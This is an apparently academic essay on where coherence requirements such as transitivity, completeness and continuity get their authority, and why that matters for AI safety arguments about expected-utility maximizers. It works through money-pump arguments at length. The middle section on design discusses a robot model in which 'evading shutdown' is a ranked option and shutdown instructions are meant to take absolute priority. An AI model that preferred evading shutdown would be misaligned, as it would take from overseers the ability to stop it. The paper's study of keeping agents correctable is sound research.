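# Where coherence requirements for idealised AI agents get their authority

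## What coherence requirements are and what could give them authority

A coherence requirement is a rule about how an agent's beliefs, preferences or intentions must fit together, whatever their content. One such rule forbids believing both a claim and its denial. Another forbids preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers study these rules as part of the theory of rationality, and economists use a mathematical version of them to model choice under uncertainty. They also matter in AI safety, because many arguments about ideal or very capable AI agents assume that the agents are coherent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes the usual argument that coherent agents act as if they maximize expected utility, that advanced AI systems will be coherent, and that aligning AI therefore means aligning an expected-utility maximizer. The second step needs a defence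 that explains why an agent should meet the requirements, or why anyone should expect it to.

### The idealised agent

The agent in these arguments has preferences, degrees of belief, and a rule for revising those degrees. Its preferences rank prospects, often called lotteries. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the description of an outcome covers everything the agent cares about. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-four chance of something worth 10, with something worth 2 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.

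Degrees of belief, or credences, are numbers from 0 to 1. The standard rule for revising them is conditionalization, under which an agent that learns E sets its new credence in H to its old credence in H given E. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that the sky will be dark at noon, and credence 0.4 that it will be dark and rain will follow. Its credence in rain given a dark sky is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it then sees a dark sky and learns nothing else, its credence in rain becomes 0.8.

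Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, combines these elements in a model of an agent that acts over time. The agent's world-model gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world, and the probability that a given action will turn one state into another. At every step, the agent uses the world-model to project its credences forward, then conditionalizes on what it observes. A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

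An agent can fit this description and still be wrong about the world. Levine's example is a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone could revise its credences and maximize expected utility without error, yet deliver the pizza to the highway.

Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons and evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. We can tell that this person is structurally irrational without knowing whether the trip is worth making. Someone who stakes their life savings on a horse race may have consistent attitudes but is substantively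 irrational, because there are strong reasons against the bet.

Coherence requirements belong to structural rationality, which is why their authority is open to question. One can ask what reason an agent has to keep its attitudes coherent, whereas it makes no sense to ask for a reason to do what the balance of reasons supports. Philosophers have not settled on an answer. Some connect coherence to another good, such as governing oneself or being interpretable to others. Critics reply that an agent can have that good without full coherence, or that it may have no reason to want that good.

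Requirements also differ in the time they cover. A synchronic requirement concerns an agent at one time. An agent with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its denial breaks one, since the two should sum to 1. A diachronic requirement concerns an agent across several times, and conditionalization is the main example. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in rain given a dark sky, then sees a dark sky and settles on credence 0.5 in rain. Its credences before and after may each obey the probability rules, so the fault, if there is one, lies in the change between them. Some philosophers deny that there are any diachronic requirements on belief, which is one reason conditionalization is more controversial than the probability rules.

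### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result connecting preferences with expected utility. In its usual form it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
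- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that yields A or else C to one that yields B or else C, with the same probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that, for all prospects A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, so any other such function has the form au + b, with a greater than 0. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

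Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how to assign numerical utilities to rewards. The method starts with two rewards, a and b, where b is better, and sets their utilities at 0 and 1, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. If a third reward c lies between them, its utility is found from a gamble on a and b that the agent considers exactly as good as c. If that gamble gives b with probability 1/5 and a otherwise, c has utility 1/5. If c is better than b, its utility is found from a gamble on a and c that the agent considers exactly as good as b. If that gamble gives an even chance of each, c has utility 2. The method fails for an agent that ranks c below b yet prefers c to every gamble between a and b, because no utility fits c. Continuity rules out such agents.

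The theorem shows what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to accept the axioms. Schwarz shows this by laying out the argument that people build on the theorem: (1) a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms; (2) preferences that satisfy the axioms can be represented by some utility function; (3) that function is the agent's true utility function; therefore, a rational agent ranks prospects by expected utility. The theorem proves only (2), so (1) and (3) need philosophical arguments. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* also treats the case for the axioms separately from the proof.

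The third premise has also drawn objections. Some later theorems construct both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences. But Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that nothing in such a theorem indicates that the constructed probabilities are the agent's actual degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, arguing that representation theorems cannot justify either probabilistic credences or maximizing expected utility.

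Writers on AI often call these results "coherence theorems", which can lead readers to think that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the axioms. Their theorem assumes the axioms, so anyone who wants to apply it to an AI agent needs a separate argument for them.

### Required, predicted or designed

The claim that an advanced AI agent "must" satisfy an axiom can mean that rationality requires it to, that a capable enough agent will in fact do so, or that designers should build it to do so. These three claims need different kinds of support, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

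In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality. This is a normative thesis, so showing that people or machines often violate an axiom does not refute it, just as common mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. Predicting from this thesis that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms requires the further premise that intelligence brings this kind of rationality with it.

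Levine offers two causes that could make the forecast come true. Competition may eliminate agents with exploitable inconsistencies, such as an agent that pays to trade its way around a cycle and ends up poorer than it began. Reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, also builds an objective into training by scoring actions with a numerical reward. Levine adds, however, that the trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal. Computational demands work against coherence. Exact updating takes a great deal of computation, and the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially, so the idealised agent needs unlimited computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara's 2022 result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms. They also question how informative the forecast would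 be even if it proved correct, since even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximizing some utility function. Elliott Thornley denies that any coherence theorem supports the forecast but takes no position on what rationality requires.

Claims about how to design an agent depend on the designers' purposes, which can favour violating an axiom. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue against building two of the four axioms into safe AI. They model a robot that learns a human's preferences and can then act, do nothing or defer to the human. They prove that the robot always remains under human supervision if the human is fully rational. But a human who must choose between options she cannot compare may choose differently on different days, which makes her look irrational to the robot. Benavoli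 and colleagues drop completeness to extend the result to this case.

They drop continuity for a different reason. They want an instruction to shut down to take absolute priority over whatever task the robot is doing. Let A be finishing the task and obeying the instruction, B obeying it with the task unfinished, and C evading shutdown. The robot prefers A to B and B to C. To give shutdown absolute priority, it must also prefer B to every gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C, which violates continuity. This argument could succeed even if rationality did require continuity, but it would then be an argument for building a slightly irrational machine. It would give an engineer with no interest in shutdown no reason to drop continuity.

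The forecast can also make the question of design pointless. If advanced systems will inevitably become expected-utility maximizers, then, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, the only hope of aligning them is to work within expected utility theory.

### Where authority might come from

Besides design, the literature contains four candidates: intuition, avoidable loss, accuracy, and the conditions for having beliefs and intentions at all.

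Arguments from loss come in two main forms. A money pump is a series of choices, known in advance, that leads an agent with certain preferences to pay for what it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. The earlier agent, with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its denial, regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 41 cents as a fair price for one that pays $1 if the claim is false. If it buys both, it spends $1.01 and collects exactly $1. An option is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect or some possible case, and worse in none. Buying both bets is dominated by keeping the money, which leaves the agent one cent better off whether the claim is true or false.

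An obvious worry is that the loss is hypothetical, since hardly anyone meets such a bookmaker and only someone with full knowledge of the agent's attitudes could inflict it. This is a particular problem for the forecast, because a loss that nobody inflicts cannot eliminate the agents who are vulnerable to it.

Accuracy is the closeness of credences to the truth, measured by a score such as the Brier score, which takes the squared distance from 1 for truths and from 0 for falsehoods. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used accuracy to argue that credences should obey the probability rules. His argument involves no bets, so it avoids the worry about absent bookmakers. But as Easwaran notes, it does not connect credences to action. Easwaran would like to supply that connection by starting from Joyce's probabilities, deriving a norm of preferring acts by their expected utility, and using that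 norm to explain why preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. This would reverse the usual order of argument, in which the axioms support expected utility.

On a constitutive view, some coherence is part of what it takes to have the attitudes in the first place. Consider the shopper again, now fully aware of believing that the trip requires getting on the bike and of not intending to do so, and without the least disposition to change either attitude. Arguably this person does not intend to go shopping at all. If that is right, the requirement reaches any system that really has intentions, artificial or not. It reaches no further, though, and a machine that merely behaves as if it had intentions would escape it. There is a second difficulty. Many philosophers hold that a genuine requirement must leave room for violation, so if incoherent attitudes were strictly impossible, a rule against them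 would have nothing to forbid. Defenders can reply that the view demands only a disposition to revise, which an agent may have and fail to act on. (Whether any of these candidates unites all the coherence requirements is a further dispute.)

### Two versions of the appeal to intuition

Intuition might do all the work, or it might enter only through the premises of other arguments.

In the strong version, the requirement itself is self-evident, and a money pump or Dutch book only illustrates it. On this view, cyclic preferences would be just as irrational in a world without traders. This fits well with the position of David Lewis, David Christensen and other philosophers that exploitability only reveals an irrationality that is already there, although one can agree with them and still look for a deeper explanation than self-evidence. The strong version's weakness is that it gives little reason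 to accept the requirement to anyone who does not share the intuition. Many decision theorists understand the completeness requirement but deny that it is a requirement of rationality.

The weak version grants that the argument supports the axiom, but holds that it moves the appeal to intuition from the axiom to its own premises. Gustafsson's case against cycles is an example. One premise, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether an option is rational at some point in a series of choices does not depend on parts of the series that the agent can no longer reach. Another, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, is that an agent that prefers X to Y must still prefer X to Y after some loss, perhaps a tiny one, makes X worse. Without this second premise, an agent could escape the pump by never being willing to pay for anything. Gustafsson supports it on the grounds that anyone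 who prefers X to Y must do so by some margin. That is plausible, but it is itself a claim about how preferences must fit together, and no threat of loss supports it.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that everyone can agree it is bad to choose what is certainly worse, but that this settles little about how an agent should reason. An agent that uses a set of probability functions instead of a single one can still avoid sure loss if it chooses its plans by a suitable rule. Deciding whether it should reason that way requires principles that people accept because "our philosophical conscience can't deny them", such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Even the principle against choosing what is certainly worse is less secure when applied across time. According to time-slice rationality, what is rational for an agent now does not depend on consistency with its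 earlier self, so a loss spread over several moments need not show that the agent was irrational at any of them.

Moving the intuition from the axiom to the premises can still be progress, because the premises may be more secure than the axiom and the same few premises may support several axioms. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. However, someone who doubts the conclusion can also take that as a reason to doubt the premises. On the strong version, a person who sees nothing wrong with being unable to rank two careers can simply reject completeness, but on the weak version they must also say which premise of the money pump is false. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to do so by questioning Decision-Tree Separability.

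## Preferences that do not run in circles

Acyclicity, the ban on preference cycles of any length, is probably the least disputed coherence requirement, but a reasonable person can still break it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar because she wants to keep her intake down. She therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

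Cycles can also come from combining several rankings. Someone who prefers whatever most voters prefer can have circular preferences even if none of the voters do. Suppose a third of the voters rank three options in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

### The standard money pump and the reply from foresight

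Suppose the coffee drinker holds a cup with one lump. A trader offers to swap it for a cup with three lumps, which she prefers, so she accepts. The trader then offers a cup with two lumps for the one with three, and she accepts again. Finally, the trader offers to return the one-lump cup in exchange for the two-lump cup and a penny. If she prefers one lump to two by enough to pay a penny, she accepts and ends up with the cup she started with and a penny less.

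This drinker treats each trade as though no other would follow. But losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not necessarily irrational, so a convincing argument has to assume that she knows the whole series of offers in advance. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she may then foresee the loss and refuse to continue trading.

Using backward induction, the drinker predicts what she would choose at the last offer, uses that to work out her choice at the offer before, and so on back to the present. At the last offer, she would pay a penny to swap two lumps for one. Accepting the middle trade would therefore leave her with one lump and a penny less, while refusing it would leave her with three lumps. She prefers the three lumps, so she would refuse. The opening offer is then a choice between ending up with three lumps and ending up with one. She takes the three lumps, stops there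 and pays nothing.

### A pump that foresight does not stop

Rabinowicz answers this reply in *Money Pump with Foresight* with a persistent trader, who makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Refusing once therefore no longer guarantees that the agent keeps what it has, and backward induction leads it to accept every trade. However, this backward induction requires the agent to predict that it would choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the agent could reach some of the later choices only after one or two irrational choices, and that two might well weaken its confidence that it will choose rationally.

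Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this difficulty in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In their case, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker again starts with one lump, and the offers stop once the drinker accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She has one lump and a penny less | She gets the second offer |
| Second | She has two lumps | She gets the third offer |
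| Third | She has three lumps | She keeps one lump |

She would accept the third offer, since she prefers three lumps to one. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps if she accepts and three if she refuses. She prefers two, so she would accept. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump and a penny less if she accepts, and two lumps if she refuses. Having one lump rather than two is worth more than a penny to her, so she pays. Yet she could have kept both the cup and the penny by refusing all three offers.

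Looking ahead does not stop her from paying here. She pays because she correctly predicts that she would otherwise swap her cup for two lumps, and she wants to prevent that.

The argument also assumes nothing about how she would behave after a lapse, so the question of trust does not arise. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would still be rational and would take the three lumps. But she would have known this, so she was irrational to refuse two lumps at the second offer, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. She would accept it because, as just shown, she cannot rationally refuse it. But she would have known this too, so she was irrational to refuse the first offer. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

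Gustafsson agrees that paying the penny is sensible given her preferences, since she cannot make her later self refuse the swaps. He criticises the preferences themselves, because their cycle prevents her from getting the free option. He also shows that a longer series of the same kind could make her pay over a million dollars, if adding a penny to both sides of a comparison never changes her preference.

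Dougherty's own repair does not rely on predictions. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A trader offers her strawberry for vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade gets her a flavour she likes better, whatever she does about the other two offers. If she accepts all three, she has the same three pints and less money. The argument applies only if Jones's preferences between flavours do not depend on what else she owns, and if accepting one trade does not cause her to accept the others. Dougherty admits that it does not cover people whose preferences are circular over single pints but not over larger stocks, although they seem just as irrational.

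### What the repaired argument assumes

The central premise of the Upfront argument is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. This seems at least as obvious as the ban on cycles. Brian Hedden, who defends time-slice rationality, has questioned the premise by comparing an agent's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose rationally but both end up worse off than they need be. Gustafsson replies that the players end up worse off because they want different things, whereas the drinker has the same preferences throughout.

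Unidimensional Continuity of Preference guarantees that the drinker will give up something, however little, to have one lump instead of two. Some awkward cases make this principle seem less secure than the ban on cycles. An agent might care only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin or the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure, and then there may be no loss small enough for the agent to accept. Gustafsson suggests replacing the loss with a chance of a loss, so that the trader gains only sometimes but still risks nothing. Or a drinker might care about sugar only as a tie-breaker and refuse to spend even a penny on having less of it. Her loss could then be in sugar, because she still prefers one lump and a few extra grains to two lumps.

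Decision-Tree Separability is more doubtful. At the third offer, for example, it has the drinker compare three lumps with one and give no weight to what she has already refused. Gustafsson defends this on the grounds that lost opportunities are sunk costs. But someone can accept the ban on cycles and still think that an earlier plan bears on what to do now. (The literature on "resolute choice" develops this idea.)

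Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, also challenges Decision-Tree Separability. The mother does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother is no longer indifferent and prefers to give the treat to Abigail, so her preference seems to depend on what might have happened. Gustafsson answers that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. This saves the premise, but makes it depend on an account of when two outcomes are the same.

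### When two outcomes count as the same

The drinker could use the same approach. She might be willing to pay a penny for one lump instead of two, but not when she could have had the one-lump cup for free. If paying in those circumstances counts as a different outcome, she can refuse the first offer without giving up any of her original preferences.

Some distinctions of this kind are clearly legitimate. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would look cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could go to Rome. If we treat staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, the cycle disappears. But if we allowed every such distinction, we could remove any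 cycle by describing each option partly in terms of what the agent turned down, and the ban on cycles would rule out no preferences.

Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice can rationally care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. According to Gustafsson, the drinker cannot rationally care for its own sake about whether a trader has turned her into a money pump. At the first offer she can still refuse to pay, so the cost is not yet sunk. But she can predict that she would not keep the one-lump cup if she refused, so Gustafsson thinks she should already regard that cup as lost.

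These are judgements about what it is reasonable to care about. They fit poorly with the usual account of structural rationality, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that account doesn't require us to decide first which attitudes are reasonable. We cannot assess Maurice that way. Two observers might agree about every choice he would make between two options and still disagree about whether his preferences are circular, because they disagree about whether it is reasonable to care about cowardice. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory. Broome argues that some restriction is necessary, since the requirements would otherwise have no force.

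It is hard to say whether this rule is more or less obvious than the ban on cycles, because the ban excludes nothing without some such rule. The rule is plausible in the abstract, but its applications can be contentious. Many people hate being taken advantage of and would give up a little to avoid it. Gustafsson has to call that concern irrational if they have it for its own sake, and I doubt that its irrationality is more obvious than the ban on cycles.

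### Acyclicity and transitivity

Transitivity requires more than acyclicity. Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about her sugar intake and cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two lumps and three, but she still prefers three lumps to one. Her strict preferences do not form a circle, but she violates transitivity because she finds one lump at least as good as two and two at least as good as three, without finding one at least as good as three.

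The Upfront Money Pump does not work on her, because it requires a strict preference at every step. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adds small charges that turn her indifference into preference. Suppose she would rather have three lumps for ten cents than one lump for free. She should also prefer two free lumps to three for ten cents, since she was indifferent between two and three before the charge. If a charge of five cents is small enough not to reverse that preference, she prefers two lumps for five cents to three for ten. But she should prefer one free lump to two for five cents, since she was also indifferent between one and two before the charge. The Upfront Money Pump therefore applies, because her strict preferences now form a circle in which she prefers three lumps for ten cents to one free lump, one free lump to two for five cents, and two for five cents to three for ten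 cents.

The argument assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a small charge to one always makes the agent prefer the other. Gustafsson concedes that this assumption is a special case of transitivity. A traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent when the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this attitude resembles a preferential gap more than true indifference, and that a variant of his money pump against such gaps applies to it.

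He also has an argument that avoids the assumption. Let the drinker choose between three gambles on the colour of a ball:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Gamble 1 gives her something better than Gamble 2 does if the ball is red, and something equally good otherwise. Gamble 2 has the same advantage over Gamble 3 if the ball is blue, and Gamble 3 has it over Gamble 1 if the ball is white. Suppose she always prefers a gamble that is better in one case and no worse in any other. Her preferences between the three gambles then form a circle. This principle is plausible, and the trips to Austin and Boston are not a counterexample. But both of Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity also assume completeness, which his argument for acyclicity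 does not need. Someone who rejects completeness can therefore accept his argument for acyclicity without accepting his arguments for transitivity.

### Whether the loss explains the fault

Even if the Upfront argument succeeds, the loss may only reveal an existing irrationality, as Lewis held about betting arguments. In a passage Levy quotes, Lewis says the real fault is having "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Levy extends the point to money pumps.

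Gustafsson assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because whether you are rational should not depend on luck. Christensen makes a similar point about betting. Gustafsson does not claim that circular preferences are likely to do harm. His assumption answers the objection that traders who would exploit such preferences are rare in practice, but it also means that the risk of losing money is not what makes the preferences irrational.

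Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, doubts that such arguments can be used to detect irrationality. They rely on a link between preferring something and paying for it, and Pettigrew argues that no version of the link works. The link cannot be a necessary one. Christensen observed that a degree of belief has many typical effects besides bets, and the same is true of preferences. Someone who prefers going to Rome to staying home will usually hope to go and fear having to stay, and could do both without being willing to pay. If the link is merely very probable, the fault might lie in the paying rather than the preference. Pettigrew imagines someone who responds to falling in love by eating nothing but mud and leaves for a week, where we would criticise the diet rather than the love.

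Perhaps, then, rationality requires agents to pay for what they prefer. Pettigrew objects that this makes the argument self-defeating. If circular preferences are irrational, rationality requires the drinker to correct them before she trades, so it never required her to pay. But a defender can restate the argument as a reductio, which doesn't assume that someone with irrational preferences should act on them. Suppose the drinker's preferences are rational. Then she has nothing to correct, and rationality requires her to act on them and pay the penny. Yet rationality also forbids her to pay for what she could have kept for free. If it cannot both require and forbid the payment, her preferences were not rational after all.

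If the loss is only a symptom, we still need to know what the fault is. In a 2013 article, Gustafsson located it in a single choice with no trader. If the original drinker is offered all three cups at once, she will prefer another to whichever she takes. Levy replies that her preferences between pairs of cups need not settle what she prefers when all three are available. Maurice, for instance, can happily choose Rome from the full list. Even an agent whose preferences really are circular could choose at random from three options, or rank them differently when they are offered together. So the agent need not be dissatisfied, but its preferences between pairs would then no longer guide it once a third option appears, and guiding choice is much of what preferences are for.

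Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) gives the best defence of the pragmatic view, on which the loss itself is the reason to avoid circular preferences. Rabinowicz observes that exploitation works only on agents who make their decisions one by one. If the drinker could settle all three offers at once, she would be choosing between one lump, one lump with a penny less, two lumps and three lumps. Her preferences might not tell her which to take, but she would have no reason to pay the penny, because keeping the same cup for free is plainly better. However, dealing with offers separately is often easier, and agents may be unable to bind their future selves. Rabinowicz therefore treats money pumps as conditional advice: if you are going to decide one thing at a time, you had better not have circular preferences.

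On this view, the loss explains why an agent should avoid cycles. But practical advice cannot rest on the principle that rationality does not depend on luck, so the strength of the reason varies with how often the agent is likely to meet such offers and how much it stands to lose. An agent that could reliably settle its whole plan in advance would have no such reason to avoid cycles. Most of us would probably still think its preferences irrational if they ran in a circle, and the pragmatic view does not explain that judgement.

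## Preferences that rank every pair of options

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. It has much less intuitive support than the ban on cycles. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo without being indifferent between them, and this doesn't seem to be a fault. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such people count as irrational under orthodox decision theory and get no advice from it, although incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 how difficult it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and Robert Aumann and others later denied that rationality requires completeness. The case for completeness therefore depends more heavily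 on an argument from loss than the case against cycles did.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

A common defence of completeness is that people have to choose in the end. On this view, an agent that always picks A over B prefers A, and an agent that sometimes picks one and sometimes the other is indifferent. AI developers often build the same assumption into their training data. Benavoli and colleagues observe that developers ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, and give them no way to say that they cannot compare the two.

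The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can lack a preference in two ways, and that slightly improving one option shows which it is. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot, so it was indifferent. Now suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If we add a dollar to the egg, she might well still have no preference. In that case she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and her preferences are incomplete. A large enough sum might make her prefer the egg, but some gaps could persist however much money we added.

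In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as the feature that gives completeness practical content. Merely relabelling an expected-utility maximizer's indifference as gaps in its preferences would make it no easier to exploit. Gustafsson also answers the objection that no finite mind could rank every possible pair of options. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. An agent could therefore have complete preferences without storing every ranking, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

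### A loss the preferences permit

Suppose the collector owns the egg. A trader will offer to swap it for the album. If she accepts, the trader will offer to return the egg for the album and a dollar. Call the egg A, the album B, and having the egg but one dollar less "A-minus". She prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between each of them and B.

She knows about both offers in advance. Her preferences allow the first swap because she does not prefer A to B, and the second because she does not prefer B to A-minus. If she makes both, she pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free.

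However, the collector doesn't have to do this. She can keep the egg, or take the album and stop there, without acting against any of her preferences, whereas the coffee drinker with circular preferences could avoid paying only by acting against hers. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and agrees that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up just trading an album for an egg.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

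To build a pump that does force the loss, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution. It applies when an agent can either keep what it has or give it up for a later choice between a worsened version of it and some alternative. If the agent has a gap between those two later options, and does not prefer the alternative to what it has now, it should keep what it has. The collector should therefore refuse to swap the egg for the album if the trader's second offer is still to come, because swapping might leave her with A-minus and cannot get her anything she prefers to the egg.

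Gustafsson derives this principle from others. Making both swaps is irrational because she pays for what she could have kept. If her preferences are rational but the series of choices is not, at least one of those choices must be irrational. The second swap cannot be irrational, since by Decision-Tree Separability only the options still open to her matter, and she prefers neither to the other. So the first swap must be irrational. He adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if she would then keep the album.

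Precaution protects the collector from the two-offer pump but exposes her to a longer one. She again starts with the egg, and the offers stop once she accepts one. None of the charges is large enough to give her a preference between the egg and the album.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She has the egg and a dollar less | She gets the second offer |
| Second | She has the egg and two dollars less | She gets the third offer |
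| Third | She has the album | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | She has the album and a dollar less | She keeps the egg |

She could either accept or refuse the fourth offer. If she refuses the third, she therefore risks ending up with the album and a dollar less, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the album, so precaution requires her to accept the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg with two dollars less and the album, and again she could choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she therefore risks losing two dollars rather than one, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the egg with a dollar less. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

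The principle of precaution is hard to accept for someone who knows what she will do. Suppose the collector always breaks ties in favour of family possessions, and so is certain that she would keep the album. She then seems to have no need of precaution. Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects, and that anyone who thinks her tie-breaking rule binds her at the second offer is rejecting Decision-Tree Separability. He is right about that, but his case for completeness then depends heavily on a premise that his opponents would naturally reject.

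### Thornley's argument against coherence theorems

In 2023 Thornley criticised the use of such arguments in AI safety. Writers in the field often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none to this effect. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems and do not involve dominated strategies. Cox's theorem concerns only degrees of belief. Dutch book results do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences.

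The Complete Class Theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. In Thornley's formulation, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. The proof represents each policy as a list of its utilities in each set of circumstances. If no available policy dominates the agent's, a hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat surface in any number of dimensions) separates the available policies from those that would dominate the agent's. The equation of that hyperplane gives the probabilities.

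But the proof requires a single utility for each outcome, and no such assignment fits the collector's preferences. She has no preference between the egg (A) and the album, so the two would need equal utilities, as would the album and A-minus. That would make the utilities of A and A-minus equal, yet A must have the higher utility. The theorem therefore assumes completeness, and cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences will pursue dominated strategies.

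Thornley argues that an agent can escape every money pump for completeness by never choosing an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. If the collector has given up the egg, this policy stops her from taking A-minus, so she keeps the album. The policy also defeats the four-offer pump. Once she has refused the egg with a dollar less, she will not accept it with two dollars less, and once she has refused the album, she will not pay a dollar for it. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the egg or the album without paying anything.

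Such a policy would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley gives a short proof that it never does, for agents that have transitive strict preferences, know in advance which offers they will get, and use backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now faces a choice between Y and Z. Because it looked ahead, it would have taken X if both Y and Z were worse, so at least one of them is not worse than X. For the policy to conflict with the agent's preferences, it would have to rule out Y for being worse than X and require Z, even though Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the fact that at least one option is not. The proof extends to longer series of choices.

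The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, because the collector's choice between the album and A-minus depends on an egg that she can no longer have. Gustafsson would say that the egg should no longer affect her choice. The dispute about rationality may come down to whose premise seems more obvious. But Thornley is disputing the forecast that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and for that it matters only whether an agent could follow the policy and would have reason to. The policy avoids what the agent itself would count as losses and never requires it to make a choice it disprefers.

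### Petersen's formal version

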